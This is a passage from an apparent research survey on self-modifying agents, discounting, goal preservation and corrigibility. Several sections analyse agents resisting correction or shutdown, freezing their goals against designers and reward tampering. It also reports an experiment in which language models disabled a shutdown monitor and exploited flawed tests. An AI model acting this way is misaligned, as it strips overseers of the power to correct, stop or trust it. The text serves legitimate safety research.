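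Skalse and Abate prove that this ambiguity is nearly universal in environments that always end within a fixed number of steps. Whatever an agent's true rewards are, some other rewards would produce the same behaviour but call for a different policy under geometric discounting, unless the geometric discount factor equals the weight the agent gives to the next step relative to the present. An outsider who wants to make an agent consistent therefore can't rely on its behaviour alone, even if they know exactly how it discounts. Schultheis and colleagues instead recover a simulated agent's discount curve from when it changes its actions, but they assume that they know its rewards and that it updates consistently.

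Tannira and Bettencourt (2026, *Why wait?*) identify a similar ambiguity in decisions about when to collect a reward. An agent should wait as long as the reward grows faster than the agent discounts it, so its choice depends only on the difference between the two rates. Someone who expects 5% growth and discounts at 8% will collect immediately, and so will someone who expects no growth and discounts at 3%. They also note that the risk of death alone predicts discount rates 10 to 100 times lower than those measured in people and animals. Taken literally, Sozou's model can therefore explain only a small part of this impatience, though doubt about whether a reward will arrive could explain more.

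We can learn more by changing what the agent knows. If we warn it about a new danger, an agent that updates on risk will become less patient, while one with frozen weights won't react. More experience or more time to think should make a noisy forecaster more patient. Gabaix and Laibson cite an experiment in which monkeys seemed to discount rewards by 10% per second in an abstract task on a computer, but hardly at all when the same delays were part of a foraging task. Below-average rewards provide another test. If rewards of some kind are worth 1 on average, the forecaster will overrate one worth only 1/2, and more so the further away it is, whereas an agent that discounts would value it less with distance.

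## Agents with geometric discounting: proofs that they keep their goals

An agent that discounts geometrically by a constant factor is time-consistent, so it has no reason to change its discounting. Several authors have argued or proved that such an agent won't change its goals either, even if it can rewrite any part of itself at any moment.

### Omohundro's argument

The argument goes back to Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), which appeared in a conference volume in 2008. A system judges a change to its goal as it judges any other action, by how well the change would serve its current goal, so it usually decides against changing. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a transcript of a short talk on the paper, Omohundro imagines an agent that loves books but adopts the goal of burning them at an arsonist's suggestion. The agent then works against its original goal.

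An agent's changes to itself affect everything it does afterwards, so the benefit of a faster algorithm and the harm from a small error in its goals both last forever. Omohundro therefore expects self-improving systems to study themselves closely and write out their goals explicitly before they change themselves.

He allows three exceptions, which all arise because an agent has to store its utility function physically. The agent's goal might refer to the stored function itself, for example if it wants that function to have the value zero for as long as possible. The function might take up so much memory that the agent gains by deleting parts it never expects to use. Or the agent might give itself a preference for retaliating and let others see it, to deter attacks.

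Omohundro's argument works if an agent that doesn't modify itself will keep the same goals. An agent that discounts geometrically will, and the later proofs used geometric discounting.

### Hibbard's Proposition 4

Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proved a version of Omohundro's claim. After every history h, Hibbard's agent uses a "self-modifying policy function" π to choose both an action a′ and the policy π′ it will use next, so π(h) = ⟨a′, π′⟩. Because π′ is the same kind of function, it can return a different policy later.

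Two equations define the value of a policy:

v(π, h) = u(h) + γ · v(π′, ha′), where ⟨a′, π′⟩ = π(h)

v(π, ha) = Σ_o ρ(o | ha) · v(π, hao)

Here u(h) is the utility of the history so far, γ is a constant discount factor between 0 and 1, and ρ(o | ha) is the probability of observing o after history h and action a. The first equation adds the present utility to the discounted value of what the successor will do. The second averages over possible observations. After every history, the optimal policy π* picks the action and successor with the highest value, and it keeps itself as the successor if that is among the best options.

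Proposition 4 states that π* always picks itself as its successor. To prove this by contradiction, suppose that after some history h, π* would rather take action a′ and hand over to a different policy π′. Then π′ must be worth more than π* after that action:

v(π′, ha′) > v(π*, ha′)

Both sides are averages over the same observations with the same probabilities, so π′ must be worth more than π* after at least one observation o, which leads to a history h′. The present utility u(h′) is the same for both policies, so we can subtract it from both sides and divide by γ. The action and successor that π′ chooses at h′ must therefore be worth more than those that π* chooses. This is impossible, because π* chooses the best available pair at every history.

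The last step requires the agent at h′ to rank its options by the same v as the agent at h, which a constant discount factor ensures. Elsewhere in the paper, Hibbard allows any discount function of the delay whose weights have a finite sum, but he uses γ here because the recursive equations need a constant factor. This requirement excludes most of the agents his paper describes. Of the four types he takes from Orseau and Ring, only the goal-seeking agent discounts geometrically, with weight 2^(−t). The reinforcement-learning and prediction-seeking agents have a constant horizon, and the knowledge-seeking agent cares only about the step m steps ahead.

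Hibbard also assumes that the environment can't read or write the agent's program, so nobody can reward the agent for having a particular utility function or change that function from outside. Another assumption is that the agent changes its policy only for a strict improvement. Hibbard thinks this is reasonable because a change that brings no improvement isn't worth the effort.

Hibbard concludes that the agent will change neither its utility function nor its temporal discount. It can still learn, because its predictions change as its history grows. He makes this learning part of the agent's definition rather than a choice, because an agent can't use its current predictions to judge whether a different way of predicting would be more accurate.

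### Two kinds of self-modification

Everitt, Filan and colleagues examined which agents Omohundro's argument applies to in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016). Their agent also has a constant discount factor γ, and its utility at each step lies between 0 and 1, so no policy can be worth more than 1 + γ + γ² + ... = 1/(1 − γ).

In this model of policy modification, each action consists of a "world action", such as a chess move, and the name of the policy that will choose the next action. The names could be computer programs. Some policies cannot have names, because if every policy could be named in an action, the set of policies would have to be larger than itself.

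In the utility modification model, the agent picks its next utility function, and its next self follows a policy that is best for that function. This gives the agent almost the same power as picking the policy directly, because any policy is best for some utility function, such as one that gives 1 if the latest action agrees with the policy and 0 otherwise.

Everitt and colleagues let the agent make any such change at any step, without penalty. This strengthens their main result, because an agent that avoids harmful changes when every change is available will also avoid them when only a few are.

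The proofs also assume that utilities and observations depend on what the agent does in the world, but not directly on how it modifies itself. This "modification independence" rules out all of Omohundro's exceptions. The agent's utility function can't refer to its own stored copy, the agent gains nothing by freeing memory, and other agents can't see that it has given itself a desire to retaliate, so they aren't deterred.

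The assumption also means that designers haven't built in a penalty for self-modification. Everitt and colleagues see this as an advantage because some rewrites are useful, such as one that makes the agent compute faster without changing its behavior. It would be hard to write a penalty that exempted these. Omohundro doubts that an aversion to self-modification would work, since a capable system could build another agent to run the modified program.

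### Three ways to value a rewrite

An agent evaluating a self-modification has to predict which policy will choose its later actions and decide which utility function to use to evaluate the results. Everitt and colleagues define two probability measures for the prediction. Under the realistic measure, the agent's policy at each step chooses the action, so the prediction includes the effects of any self-modification. Under the ignorant measure, the agent's current policy chooses every action, even after the agent has replaced it.

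They combine these measures with two choices of utility function. At step t, the three resulting values are

hedonistic: E_ignorant [ Σ_{k ≥ t} γ^(k−t) · u_{k+1}(h_k) ]

ignorant: E_ignorant [ Σ_{k ≥ t} γ^(k−t) · u_t(h_k) ]

realistic: E_realistic [ Σ_{k ≥ t} γ^(k−t) · u_t(h_k) ]

where h_k is the history of world actions and observations up to step k, and u_t is the agent's utility function at step t.

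| Agent | Utility function that judges the future | Who the agent expects to act | Attitude to self-modification | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have at each later step | Its present policy | Seeks it | Cares only about surviving to enjoy its new utility |
| Ignorant | Its present one | Its present policy | Indifferent | Damages itself by accident |
| Realistic | Its present one | Whichever policy is then in force | Avoids harmful changes | Resists correction |

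Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent that plays chess by submitting its moves as text. A bug in the interface also lets it submit a command that sets its utility to 1 in every situation. Suppose that γ is 0.9, that the agent earns an average of 0.3 per move if it plays well, and that it can send the command together with one last good move. After the command, all moves are equally good to it, so it plays carelessly and earns only 0.05 per move by its original utility function.

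| Agent | Value of keeping its utility function | Value of setting its utility to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 3 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 3 | 3 |
| Realistic | 3 | 0.75 |

If the hedonistic agent rewrites its utility function to return 1 at every step, it expects a total value of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. No policy can be worth more, so this rewrite is optimal for the agent whatever its original goal was (Theorem 14). Correctly predicting its later actions wouldn't stop it from making the change, because the rewritten agent will get a utility of 1 however badly it plays.

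The ignorant agent values both options at 3 because it judges the future by its original utility function and expects to keep playing well after the rewrite. More generally, Theorem 15 states that an ignorant agent assigns the same value to any two policies that differ only in which successor they choose. It has no wish to rewrite itself, but nothing stops it from doing so. If it happens to send the command, it will earn 0.75 instead of the 3 it expected.

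The realistic agent counts 0.3 for its last good move and 0.05 for each careless move after that, for a discounted total of 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.75. It therefore does not modify its utility function.

Designers could easily build either faulty agent by mistake. If they assume that the agent stands outside its environment and can't affect its own workings, they will usually build an ignorant one. If they build an agent to maximise whatever utility it receives at each step, as in reinforcement learning, the result may be hedonistic. Everitt and colleagues consider this the worse mistake because a hedonistic agent that has rewritten itself might resist anyone who tries to turn it off, though they add that it might equally not care.

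### Why a realistic agent keeps its goals

Theorem 16 applies to a realistic agent that starts with an optimal policy π_1. Let Q_1(h, a) be the value of taking action a after history h, as judged by the original utility function and the realistic measure. Here a includes the choice of successor. If π_t is the policy that the agent has after any series of self-modifications, then

Q_1(h, π_t(h)) = Q_1(h, π_1(h))

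for every history h that the agent can actually reach. Its current policy therefore always chooses an action as good as the one its original policy would have chosen, by the original standard.

The proof is by induction. The first action is optimal because π_1 is. Suppose that the agent's action at step t is optimal, but that it hands over to a policy π_{t+1} that would choose badly after some observation. The agent could instead have taken the same world action and handed over to π_1. This would have been at least as good after every observation, and strictly better after the one where π_{t+1} chooses badly. Since the agent gives every observation a positive probability, the alternative has a higher expected value, which contradicts the assumption that the action at step t was optimal. So π_{t+1} must also choose optimally after every observation.

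The theorem covers only histories the agent can reach, so it allows some large rewrites. A chess agent that always opens with its king's pawn could delete everything it knows about games that it opens with its queen's pawn, because those games never occur. It can't delete its replies to an opponent's unlikely moves, because it gives each of those moves some probability. Deleting the queen's pawn games does no harm as long as the model is right, but it would matter if a fault in the interface ever moved the wrong pawn.

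Theorem 16 also doesn't rule out other kinds of cheating. Everitt and colleagues note that the chess agent might still tamper with the program that reports its reward. The agent's utility function would stay the same, but its input would be false.

Hibbard proved only that some optimal policy never modifies itself, and he assumed that the agent keeps its policy when a change would be equally good. Everitt and colleagues let the agent break ties in any way and show that every optimal policy makes only harmless changes. Their result is more useful for safety, since designers want to know that nothing can go wrong. Everitt and colleagues also point out that Hibbard's proposition holds for ignorant agents. An ignorant agent can't see the harm that a rewrite would do, so it would keep its policy only because of Hibbard's tie-breaking rule.

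### Keeping one's impatience

A geometric agent that preserves its goals also preserves its degree of impatience, as Hibbard states directly. In the model of Everitt and colleagues, the agent can't edit its discount factor γ, but it could switch to a policy that is best for a different discount factor.

Suppose an agent with γ = 0.9 will have to choose between a utility of 0.50 at the next step and 0.54 one step later. It values these at 0.450 and 0.437, so it wants its next self to take the 0.50. A successor with a discount factor of 0.95 would value the later reward at 0.513 at the next step, so it would wait. Becoming more patient would therefore reduce utility, as the present agent discounts it, by about 0.013. Becoming less patient would also reduce it whenever the change altered a choice.

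Even an extremely short-sighted agent with geometric discounting keeps its goals. If its designers mistakenly set the discount factor too low, the agent won't correct it, although an outside observer might think it would benefit from looking further ahead. Miller and Yampolskiy's hyperbolic agent, by contrast, becomes more patient every day after it freezes its weights.

### Agents that make small mistakes

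These proofs assume that the agent always finds the best action. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, asked what happens if its actions can fall short of the best by a small amount ε. They measure how much value the agent has lost after t steps, from the point of view of someone who still has the original utility function at that time. In the worst case, and up to a constant multiple, the loss is

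min( ε / γ^(t−1), 1/(1 − γ) )

so it can grow exponentially until the agent has lost everything it could have earned.

The loss grows because the agent discounts the distant future. Let γ be 0.9 and ε be 0.01. A rewrite that makes the agent useless from step 67 onwards destroys up to 10 units of value, measured at that step. At step 1, the agent multiplies this loss by 0.9^66, which makes it less than 0.01. The loss is then within the agent's margin of error, ε, so it may accept the rewrite.

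| Discount factor | Most the agent could earn | First step at which it may have lost everything, with ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 9 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 67 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 918 |

The agent's first self has no reason to object, because the loss is never more than ε by its own weights, but the people who have to live with the agent at step 67 do. Constant discounting makes the agent's selves agree about how to compare future rewards, but an early self still gives little weight to rewards that come much later.

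Mistaken knowledge does less damage than imperfect choices. If the agent's utility function is wrong by up to ε, but it always chooses the best action under that function, its loss can't exceed about 2ε/(1 − γ), however long it runs. If its discount factor is wrong, its loss doesn't grow over time either. In both cases the agent keeps pursuing a slightly wrong objective, and the ability to modify itself doesn't make that objective worse.

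These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that every imperfect agent will do this badly. But the worst cases show that we can't extend Theorem 16 to real systems just by assuming that those systems are nearly perfect.

### Resistance to correction

Even a perfect agent that keeps its goals can be a problem for its designers. Everitt and colleagues name three costs.

The first is that the agent will resist correction if its designers gave it the wrong utility function. In the chess example, suppose the designers plan to replace the agent's utility function after its next move, and the agent expects the new version to earn only 0.05 per move as measured by the current function. Accepting the change is worth 0.75 to the agent and preventing it is worth 3, so the agent would give up all its earnings for 13 moves to prevent it. With a discount factor of 0.99, it would give them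 up for 173 moves, because a more patient agent loses more from a permanent change.

The agent may also refuse to learn what people want. Some designs start with a provisional utility function and replace it as the agent learns more about human values. A realistic agent judges the future by its current utility function, so it would prefer to modify itself to stop learning.

Designers can avoid this by building the learning into a single, fixed function. Daniel Dewey proposed an agent with several candidate utility functions, each with a probability that depends on what the agent has observed. If the agent maximises the probability-weighted average of the candidates, its history determines the weights but the function never changes. Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) restates his earlier result, discusses Dewey's option, and adds that an agent's definition can include changes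 to its utility function. The agent then has no reason to block a change, because its present standard already allows for it.

The third drawback concerns exploration. An agent may need to try actions that look inferior to discover mistakes in its model of the world. Designers often make agents do this by having them occasionally act at random. These random actions lower the agent's expected utility according to its current beliefs, so a realistic agent may remove them from its program and keep a wrong model indefinitely.

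### Goals that accept updates

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) offers a way to remove the first drawback. A goal is corrigible if it gives the agent no incentive to avoid changes that its designers request through designated channels. Hudson defines a goal as a reward function together with a discount factor, and converts almost any goal into a corrigible one by changing both.

The agent first gets the option to refuse an update at no cost. This removes any reason to prevent updates by more elaborate means. Hudson then sets the discount factor to 0, so that the agent cares only about the reward for its present action, and defines that reward as

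R_C(s, a_i) = Q_G(s, a_0) + δ if i = 1, and Q_G(s, a_0) if i = 0

where s is the current state, a_0 means taking action a and refusing any update, and a_1 means taking the same action and accepting it. Q_G gives the long-run value under the original goal. The agent therefore gets the reward it would deserve for refusing the update, whether it refuses or not, plus a small bonus δ for accepting.

In Hudson's example, an agent has to cross a tile where it may receive a request to shut down. It can make a detour to press a button that blocks such requests. Suppose reaching the target is worth 1, the direct route takes 5 steps, the detour takes 8, the chance of a request is one half, and the original discount factor is 0.9.

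| Action | Value under the original goal | Reward under the transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Go directly, refuse shutdown | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Go directly, accept shutdown | 0.30 | 0.59 + δ |
| Press the button, refuse shutdown | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Press the button, accept shutdown | 0.43 | 0.43 + δ |

With the original goal, the agent goes directly and refuses to shut down. If its designers take away the option to refuse, it presses the button, because 0.43 is more than 0.30. With the transformed goal, it goes directly and accepts shutdown.

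The transformed agent still plans for the long run, because the original discount factor of 0.9 is built into the value Q_G assigns to each action. But it doesn't care what goal its next self will have, since it gives no weight to later rewards. An agent with a discount factor of 0 fails the test for time consistency, because its later selves care about rewards that its present self ignores. The present self still has no reason to bind them, because it is indifferent to everything they might do.

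Hudson proves that the transformation makes a goal corrigible without reducing performance before an update arrives. The proof covers goals that place no value on the agent's own goal for its own sake. It also assumes that two agents with different goals have the same effect on the world if they take the same actions. An agent might still build an incorrigible successor, so Hudson adds a version that penalises this. That version requires a known list of the actions that create such agents.

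In a grid world like the one in the example, agents trained with the transformed goal usually behaved as intended, while agents trained by other methods almost never did. Hudson also tested three language models on coding tasks that they could pass only by exploiting flaws in the tests. The models knew that a monitor would shut them down if it detected this intention in their reasoning. When they could disable the monitor, they did so 73% of the time with the ordinary goal and 1% of the time with the transformed one. The transformed goal made them easier to stop but did not make them behave better on the tasks, since they still exploited the tests in about 92% of cases. Hudson only described the goal in the prompt, so the experiment shows that the models can follow such a goal when asked, but not that training would give them one.

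### Goals that change slowly

Goertzel (2024), in *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, doubts that designers can keep an advanced system's goals from changing by making part of its program unchangeable, because the system could work around that part or persuade someone to change it. Goertzel would instead give the system a "metagoal" about how its goals should develop, which could be either to keep them nearly constant or to let them change at a moderate pace.

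The proposals for keeping goals constant use the contraction mapping theorem. If each round of self-revision shrinks the distance between any two possible versions of the system by at least a fixed proportion, such as one half, then repeated revision brings the system ever closer to a single version that further revision leaves unchanged. Goertzel applies the theorem to probability distributions over the system's possible states, but only sketches the proofs.

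A contraction provides a different kind of stability from Theorem 16. It leads to the same end state from every starting point, so the system may settle on goals other than the ones it started with. Everitt and colleagues prove that their agent keeps serving its original utility function. Goertzel's metagoals also limit how far a system's goals move between revisions, and this limit doesn't depend on how the system discounts rewards. A realistic agent would accept gradual change in its goals only if its original utility function assigned some value to that change.

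### Keeping the ability to learn

An agent can keep its goals and still lose its ability to learn. Everitt and colleagues leave this possibility out, because their agent can edit its policy or utility function but not its beliefs. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, study an agent that can change how it learns and accepts any change that it can prove will immediately raise its utility.

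In their example, the agent learns to sort points on a line into two classes by the sign of a polynomial. It may raise the polynomial's degree by one whenever this improves its score on the data it has. But a polynomial of high enough degree can fit any labels, even random ones, so a good fit to the old data is then no evidence that the polynomial will classify new data correctly.

Wang and colleagues prove that the agent keeps a guarantee that it can learn from a limited sample, whatever the source of the data, if and only if there is a limit on the capacity of all the models it might ever adopt, taken together. Capacity is roughly how many different patterns the models could fit. They suggest that an agent should accept a change only if it improves performance on separate test data by a set margin and keeps capacity below a cap that depends on the amount of data.

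This agent's rule for accepting changes has no discount factor, because it considers only the immediate gain in utility. A realistic agent with a high discount factor might reject the same change because of the later losses from learning badly. But it would have to foresee those losses, which is difficult for an agent whose knowledge comes from the same limited data.

In *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) apply this idea to human correction. They call an agent "teachable" if it can still learn from new human feedback after any series of self-modifications that its designers allow. They describe a learner that responds to both task rewards and human corrections. If the corrections tend to lower its reward, it has a reason to edit its update rule so that they count for less. It may keep improving at its task and passing familiar tests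 while each correction has less effect. Such an agent could become almost impossible to correct even if it never changes its utility function or tries to stop its designers from sending feedback.

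## The same proofs with inconsistent discounting

The agents in these proofs discount geometrically, so their later selves always agree with them about what to do. Miller and Yampolskiy call it a "trap" to assume every rational AGI has such time-consistent preferences. If an agent instead resets its discount weights at every step, the proofs no longer show that it will not modify itself.

Suppose that at time 2 an agent can take a reward of 1 or wait until time 3 for a reward of 1.5. Its only other choice is at time 1, when it can rewrite its time-2 self without losing any reward. One version of the agent discounts quasi-hyperbolically, with a weight of 1 on the present and 0.5 on every later date. Another discounts geometrically, with a factor of 0.9.

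| Agent | Value at time 1 of taking the 1 | Value at time 1 of waiting | Value at time 2 of taking the 1 | Value at time 2 of waiting | Gain from a rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quasi-hyperbolic | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Geometric | 0.9 | 1.215 | 1 | 1.35 | 0 |

The quasi-hyperbolic agent's time-1 self wants to wait, but its time-2 self takes the reward of 1. By making the time-2 self wait, the time-1 self gets an outcome it values at 0.75 instead of one it values at 0.5. Both selves of the geometric agent want to wait, so that agent gains nothing by rewriting itself.

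If the immediate reward is r instead of 1, the rewrite is worth 0.75 − 0.5r to the quasi-hyperbolic agent whenever r lies between 0.75 and 1.5. This is nearly 0.375 just above 0.75 and falls to zero at 1.5. Outside that range the two selves agree. (In the model of Lattimore and Hutter, rewards can't exceed 1. Dividing both rewards by 1.5 satisfies this limit and reduces the gain from 0.25 to about 0.17, but doesn't change any choice.)

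### Where the proofs fail

Hibbard proved by contradiction that an optimal agent never hands over to a different policy. The same argument fails for the quasi-hyperbolic agent. Suppose its time-1 self hands over to a policy that waits, valuing that policy at 0.5 × 1.5 and its usual behaviour at 0.5 × 1. Cancelling the common factor of 0.5 leaves 1.5 > 1. In Hibbard's proof, the inequality left after cancelling is the later self's own comparison, so it contradicts the assumption that the later self already chooses what it thinks best. Here the time-2 self values waiting at 0.75 and its usual behaviour at 1, so it does choose what it thinks best, and there is no contradiction.

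The notation in Hibbard's paper shows where the difference gets lost. His general definition of value is

v_t(h) = w(|h| − t) · u(h) + max_a v_t(ha)

where |h| is the length of the history h, w gives the weight for each delay, and t is the time of the self that makes the evaluation. When Hibbard turns to self-modification, he replaces w with a constant factor γ and drops the t. This is harmless for a geometric agent, because moving from one self to the next multiplies all the remaining values by the same number. For any other w, the t has to stay, and the last step of the proof then compares v_t with v_{t+1}, which may rank the options differently.

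The proof doesn't need the factor to be constant, though. If each date keeps one weight d_t for all selves, we can replace γ at time t with the ratio d_{t+1}/d_t. For a hyperbolic agent that has frozen its weights, these ratios are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on. The ratio on each date is the same for both policies, so it cancels, and the later self ranks the options as the earlier one did. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) makes a similar replacement to extend its results on a very general learning agent to other time-consistent weights. That extension requires weights that decay faster than a geometric sequence, so it doesn't cover the frozen hyperbolic agent, whose weights decay more slowly.

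The proof by Everitt and colleagues fails at a different point. They judge every later policy by one fixed sum, which uses the original utility function and a single set of weights. To show that the agent won't accept a bad successor, they compare that successor with the original policy π_1, which they assume is optimal by the first self's standard. But if π_1 is the rule "do what is best by today's weights", it isn't optimal by that standard, because it takes the 1 at time 2 and a successor that waits is better by 0.25. The quasi-hyperbolic agent doesn't meet the theorem's conditions, so it isn't a counterexample.

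In a footnote, Tětek and colleagues say that these results hold for any temporal discounting "by simple utility scaling". This scaling works if each date has a single fixed weight, but not if the agent resets the weights. In our example, the reward of 1 at time 2 would become 0.5 for the time-1 self and stay at 1 for the time-2 self.

### When a rewrite can pay

The two agents in the example illustrate a general rule. Suppose that each later self makes a new plan using its own discount weights, and that the first self can replace its successors with any policy without losing any reward or otherwise affecting the world. Then the first self strictly gains from replacing its successors in at least one environment if and only if the agent's discount matrix is time-inconsistent.

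This rule combines two results of Lattimore and Hutter with the free self-modification in Everitt and colleagues' model, and is not quoted from a paper. It needs one qualification about what the first self cares about.

First, suppose the discount matrix is inconsistent. Then the self at some later time k has a discount vector that isn't a multiple of the first self's on the dates still ahead, so the two selves give some pair of those dates different relative weights. As in Lattimore and Hutter's test for consistency, we can set a reward on each of the two dates so that the first self prefers one reward and the self at time k prefers the other. If this is the only choice in the environment, the first self gains by replacing the self at time k. In our example, k is 2 and the rewards are 1 and 1.5.

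If the discount matrix is consistent, every later discount vector is a multiple of the first, so a policy that is best for one self is best for all of them. Under Lattimore and Hutter's Proposition 20, such an agent gets the highest value any policy could give it, even if it re-plans at every step and breaks ties differently each time. Rewriting itself therefore can't increase that value in any environment.

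The rule holds for both naive and sophisticated agents. Proposition 20 also covers the equilibrium policies that sophisticated agents follow. In the environment with a single choice, both kinds of agent act the same way at time k.

However, the first self gains from a rewrite only if it gives some weight to the dates in dispute. Hudson's transformed agent, which cares only about the reward for its present action, is inconsistent but gains nothing from a rewrite. The same is true if the first self cares only about the first ten steps and the selves begin to disagree at the eleventh.

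An agent that cares only about the next step's reward is very different, although its horizon is hardly longer. Hibbard describes one agent with such weights. Its first self cares only about the reward at time 2, but its time-2 self cares only about the reward at time 3 and would give up all of the time-2 reward to improve it even slightly. The first self could therefore gain everything it cares about by rewriting itself.

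The rule also requires that a rewrite affect the world only through the successors' choices. If other agents can see the rewrite, even a consistent agent may gain from rewriting itself, as in Omohundro's retaliation example. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes another case, in which an agent changes its reward function because its user's reaction might reveal something useful.

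### What happens if the agent does nothing

The value of a self-modification depends on what would happen without it. Everitt and colleagues have two models of self-modification, which differ in what an unmodified agent keeps. In one, the agent keeps its policy, and in the other, it keeps its utility function and its next self recomputes the best policy for it. An agent that discounts geometrically does the same thing in both models, because re-planning leads it back to its old plan.

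For a quasi-hyperbolic agent, the incentive to self-modify depends on whether the model has the agent keep its policy by default or only its utility function. Suppose the initial policy is the time-1 self's complete plan, which includes waiting at time 2. If the agent keeps this policy, it waits, and it gains nothing from a rewrite. It seems as stable as a geometric agent, and the theorem of Everitt and colleagues applies to it, with the time-1 weights in place of the powers of γ. But keeping the plan binds the time-2 self, which would take the 1 if it used its own weights. If the agent keeps only its utility function, the time-2 self does use its own weights and takes the 1, so the incentive of 0.25 appears.

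According to *Equilibrium policies when preferences are time inconsistent* (2008), an agent with inconsistent discounting can carry out one self's best plan only if that self has the power to lock in policy for all later times. In a model where the agent starts with a complete plan and keeps it by default, the first self already has this power.

The general rule assumes that later selves re-plan. Lattimore and Hutter call the resulting behaviour the mixed policy, since at each step the agent acts on the plan that is best by that step's weights. Hibbard's agent re-plans too, because he defines its policy as the best choice after every history.

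We can't tell whether a program re-plans by checking whether its code changes. A game-playing program that searches ahead at every move re-plans using the same code. A program that only looks up responses in a table it computed earlier doesn't re-plan. Everitt and colleagues similarly count a standard learning algorithm as following a single policy, even though its choice in a given situation changes as it learns.

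If the agent is sophisticated, its later selves follow an equilibrium by default, so the value of a rewrite depends on which equilibrium the agent expects. There may be far more than two. Benthall and Lujan cite Krusell and Smith, who found a continuum of equilibria when they put quasi-hyperbolic discounting into a standard model of economic growth.

The way an agent learns may determine whether it notices the incentive. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* suggests that some variants of SARSA, which values an action by what the agent actually does next, may naturally produce realistic agents, and that Q-learning, which values an action by the best thing the agent could do next, may naturally produce ignorant ones. The paper is about agents whose reward function changes, but resetting discount weights should have a similar effect. A quasi-hyperbolic agent that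 values actions as Q-learning does would expect its time-2 self to wait, so it would see no need for a rewrite.

### From unstable to frozen goals

Suppose the time-1 self makes one free and complete rewrite, so that all later selves keep its weights. The agent is then consistent, so the proofs by Hibbard and by Everitt and colleagues apply to it once we replace the powers of γ with the frozen weights. Omohundro's claim that agents protect their goals describes this agent only after the rewrite.

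The frozen agent also protects its weights from its designers. At time 2 it gives the same weight to times 2 and 3, so it prefers the reward of 1.5 to the reward of 1. If its designers try to restore the original weights, it expects to end up with the reward of 1, so it would give up as much as half a unit of reward at time 2 to stop them.

Before the rewrite, the agent would have welcomed some corrections to its discounting. If its designers had turned its time-2 self into a geometric discounter with a factor of 0.9, that self would have waited, and the change would have been worth the full 0.25 to the time-1 self. After the rewrite, no change to its discounting can be worth anything to the agent. Designers who dislike an agent's discount function may therefore find it easier to correct before the agent first rewrites itself.

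*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* illustrates this resistance in a grid world. The designers want the agent to gather diamonds, but its initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. If the agent passes its user, the user corrects the function. An agent that takes this correction into account walks around the user and gathers rocks, while one that ignores it has no reason to avoid the user and ends up gathering diamonds.

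Foresight has the same two effects in our example. An agent that foresees its time-2 choice will freeze its weights and then resist correction. An agent without this foresight will do neither, so it stays correctable but takes the 1 at time 2. The paper leaves open which design is better, since that depends on whether protecting the reward function from accidents matters more than letting the user change it.

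A frozen agent can still lose its goals through small mistakes, but perhaps more slowly than a geometric one. Tětek and colleagues found that a geometric agent's loss is at most its margin of error, ε, divided by the weight its first self gives to the later date, a limit that grows exponentially. If we apply the same reasoning to a frozen hyperbolic agent, the limit m steps after the freeze is ε(1 + m), which grows only linearly. With ε = 0.01, the frozen agent can have lost at most 0.67 after 66 steps, by which time a geometric agent with a discount factor of 0.9 may have lost everything.

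### Rewrites that cost something or cover too little

In the example, the time-1 self won't make a rewrite that carries a penalty above 0.25. The agent then stays inconsistent, and each later self may face the same problem with its own successors.

A self that can bind only the next self may have to rely on that self to bind the one after it. For the quasi-hyperbolic agent in the example, a chain of such bindings works as well as a complete rewrite if each binding is free. This is because every self gives equal weight to all dates after its own, so all the selves before a given choice agree about it. But each self has to renew the binding, and if one doesn't, the next will act on its own weights.

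A hyperbolic agent can't rely on such a chain even if each self can freely bind the next. Suppose an agent weights a reward t days away by 1/(1+t) and will choose on Wednesday between a reward of 7 that day and a reward of 10 on Thursday. Its Monday self prefers to wait (2.5 against 2.33). But only the Tuesday self can bind the Wednesday self, and it prefers the 7 (3.5 against 3.33), so the Monday self's plan fails.

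An agent that can only remove options may also bind itself too tightly. Research on *commitment vs flexibility* examines devices that remove options for people whose tastes may shift unexpectedly. People with self-control problems face a trade-off, while others do best to keep all their options. The trade-off appears in our example if the immediate reward has probability p of being 2 instead of 1. Both selves would want to take the 2.

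If the time-1 self removes the immediate reward, it gets 0.75 for certain. If it leaves the choice open, it can expect 0.5 + 0.5p, so removing the reward is better only if p is below one half. Freezing the weights is worth 0.75 + 0.25p, which is better than either alternative unless the agent knows what the immediate reward will be, because a frozen time-2 self takes an immediate reward of 2 and turns down an immediate reward of 1.

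A later self may undo a binding if it has both a motive and the means. If the time-1 self changes only the policy, the time-2 self still has its old weights and prefers the 1 by a margin of 0.25. It will restore the old policy if the penalty for doing so is smaller than that margin. A weak lock is therefore worse than no lock. If breaking the lock carries a penalty of 0.2 at time 2, the time-2 self will break it and take the 1, an outcome the time-1 self values at 0.4, compared with 0.5 if there were no lock. A penalty above 0.25 is enough to keep the new policy in place.

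In the model of Everitt and colleagues, this kind of reversal can't happen when the agent changes its policy, because the policy in force also chooses the next one and no other part of the agent has preferences of its own. In a real program, one component might choose actions while another decides which changes to make to the code. If the agent froze the weights in only the first component, the second would go on resetting its own weights and might reverse the change. Freezing the weights in both removes any motive for the agent's later selves to undo the rewrite, so the agent doesn't need a lock.

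The time-1 self could also remove the motive by giving its successors a utility function that rewards them only for following the plan. They would then follow the plan however they discounted later dates, as long as they gave some weight to the present. But they would follow it even if the time-1 self had made a mistake in working it out. An agent with frozen weights could correct the mistake, because it would still care about the rewards the plan was meant to bring.

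## AIXI and later universal agents

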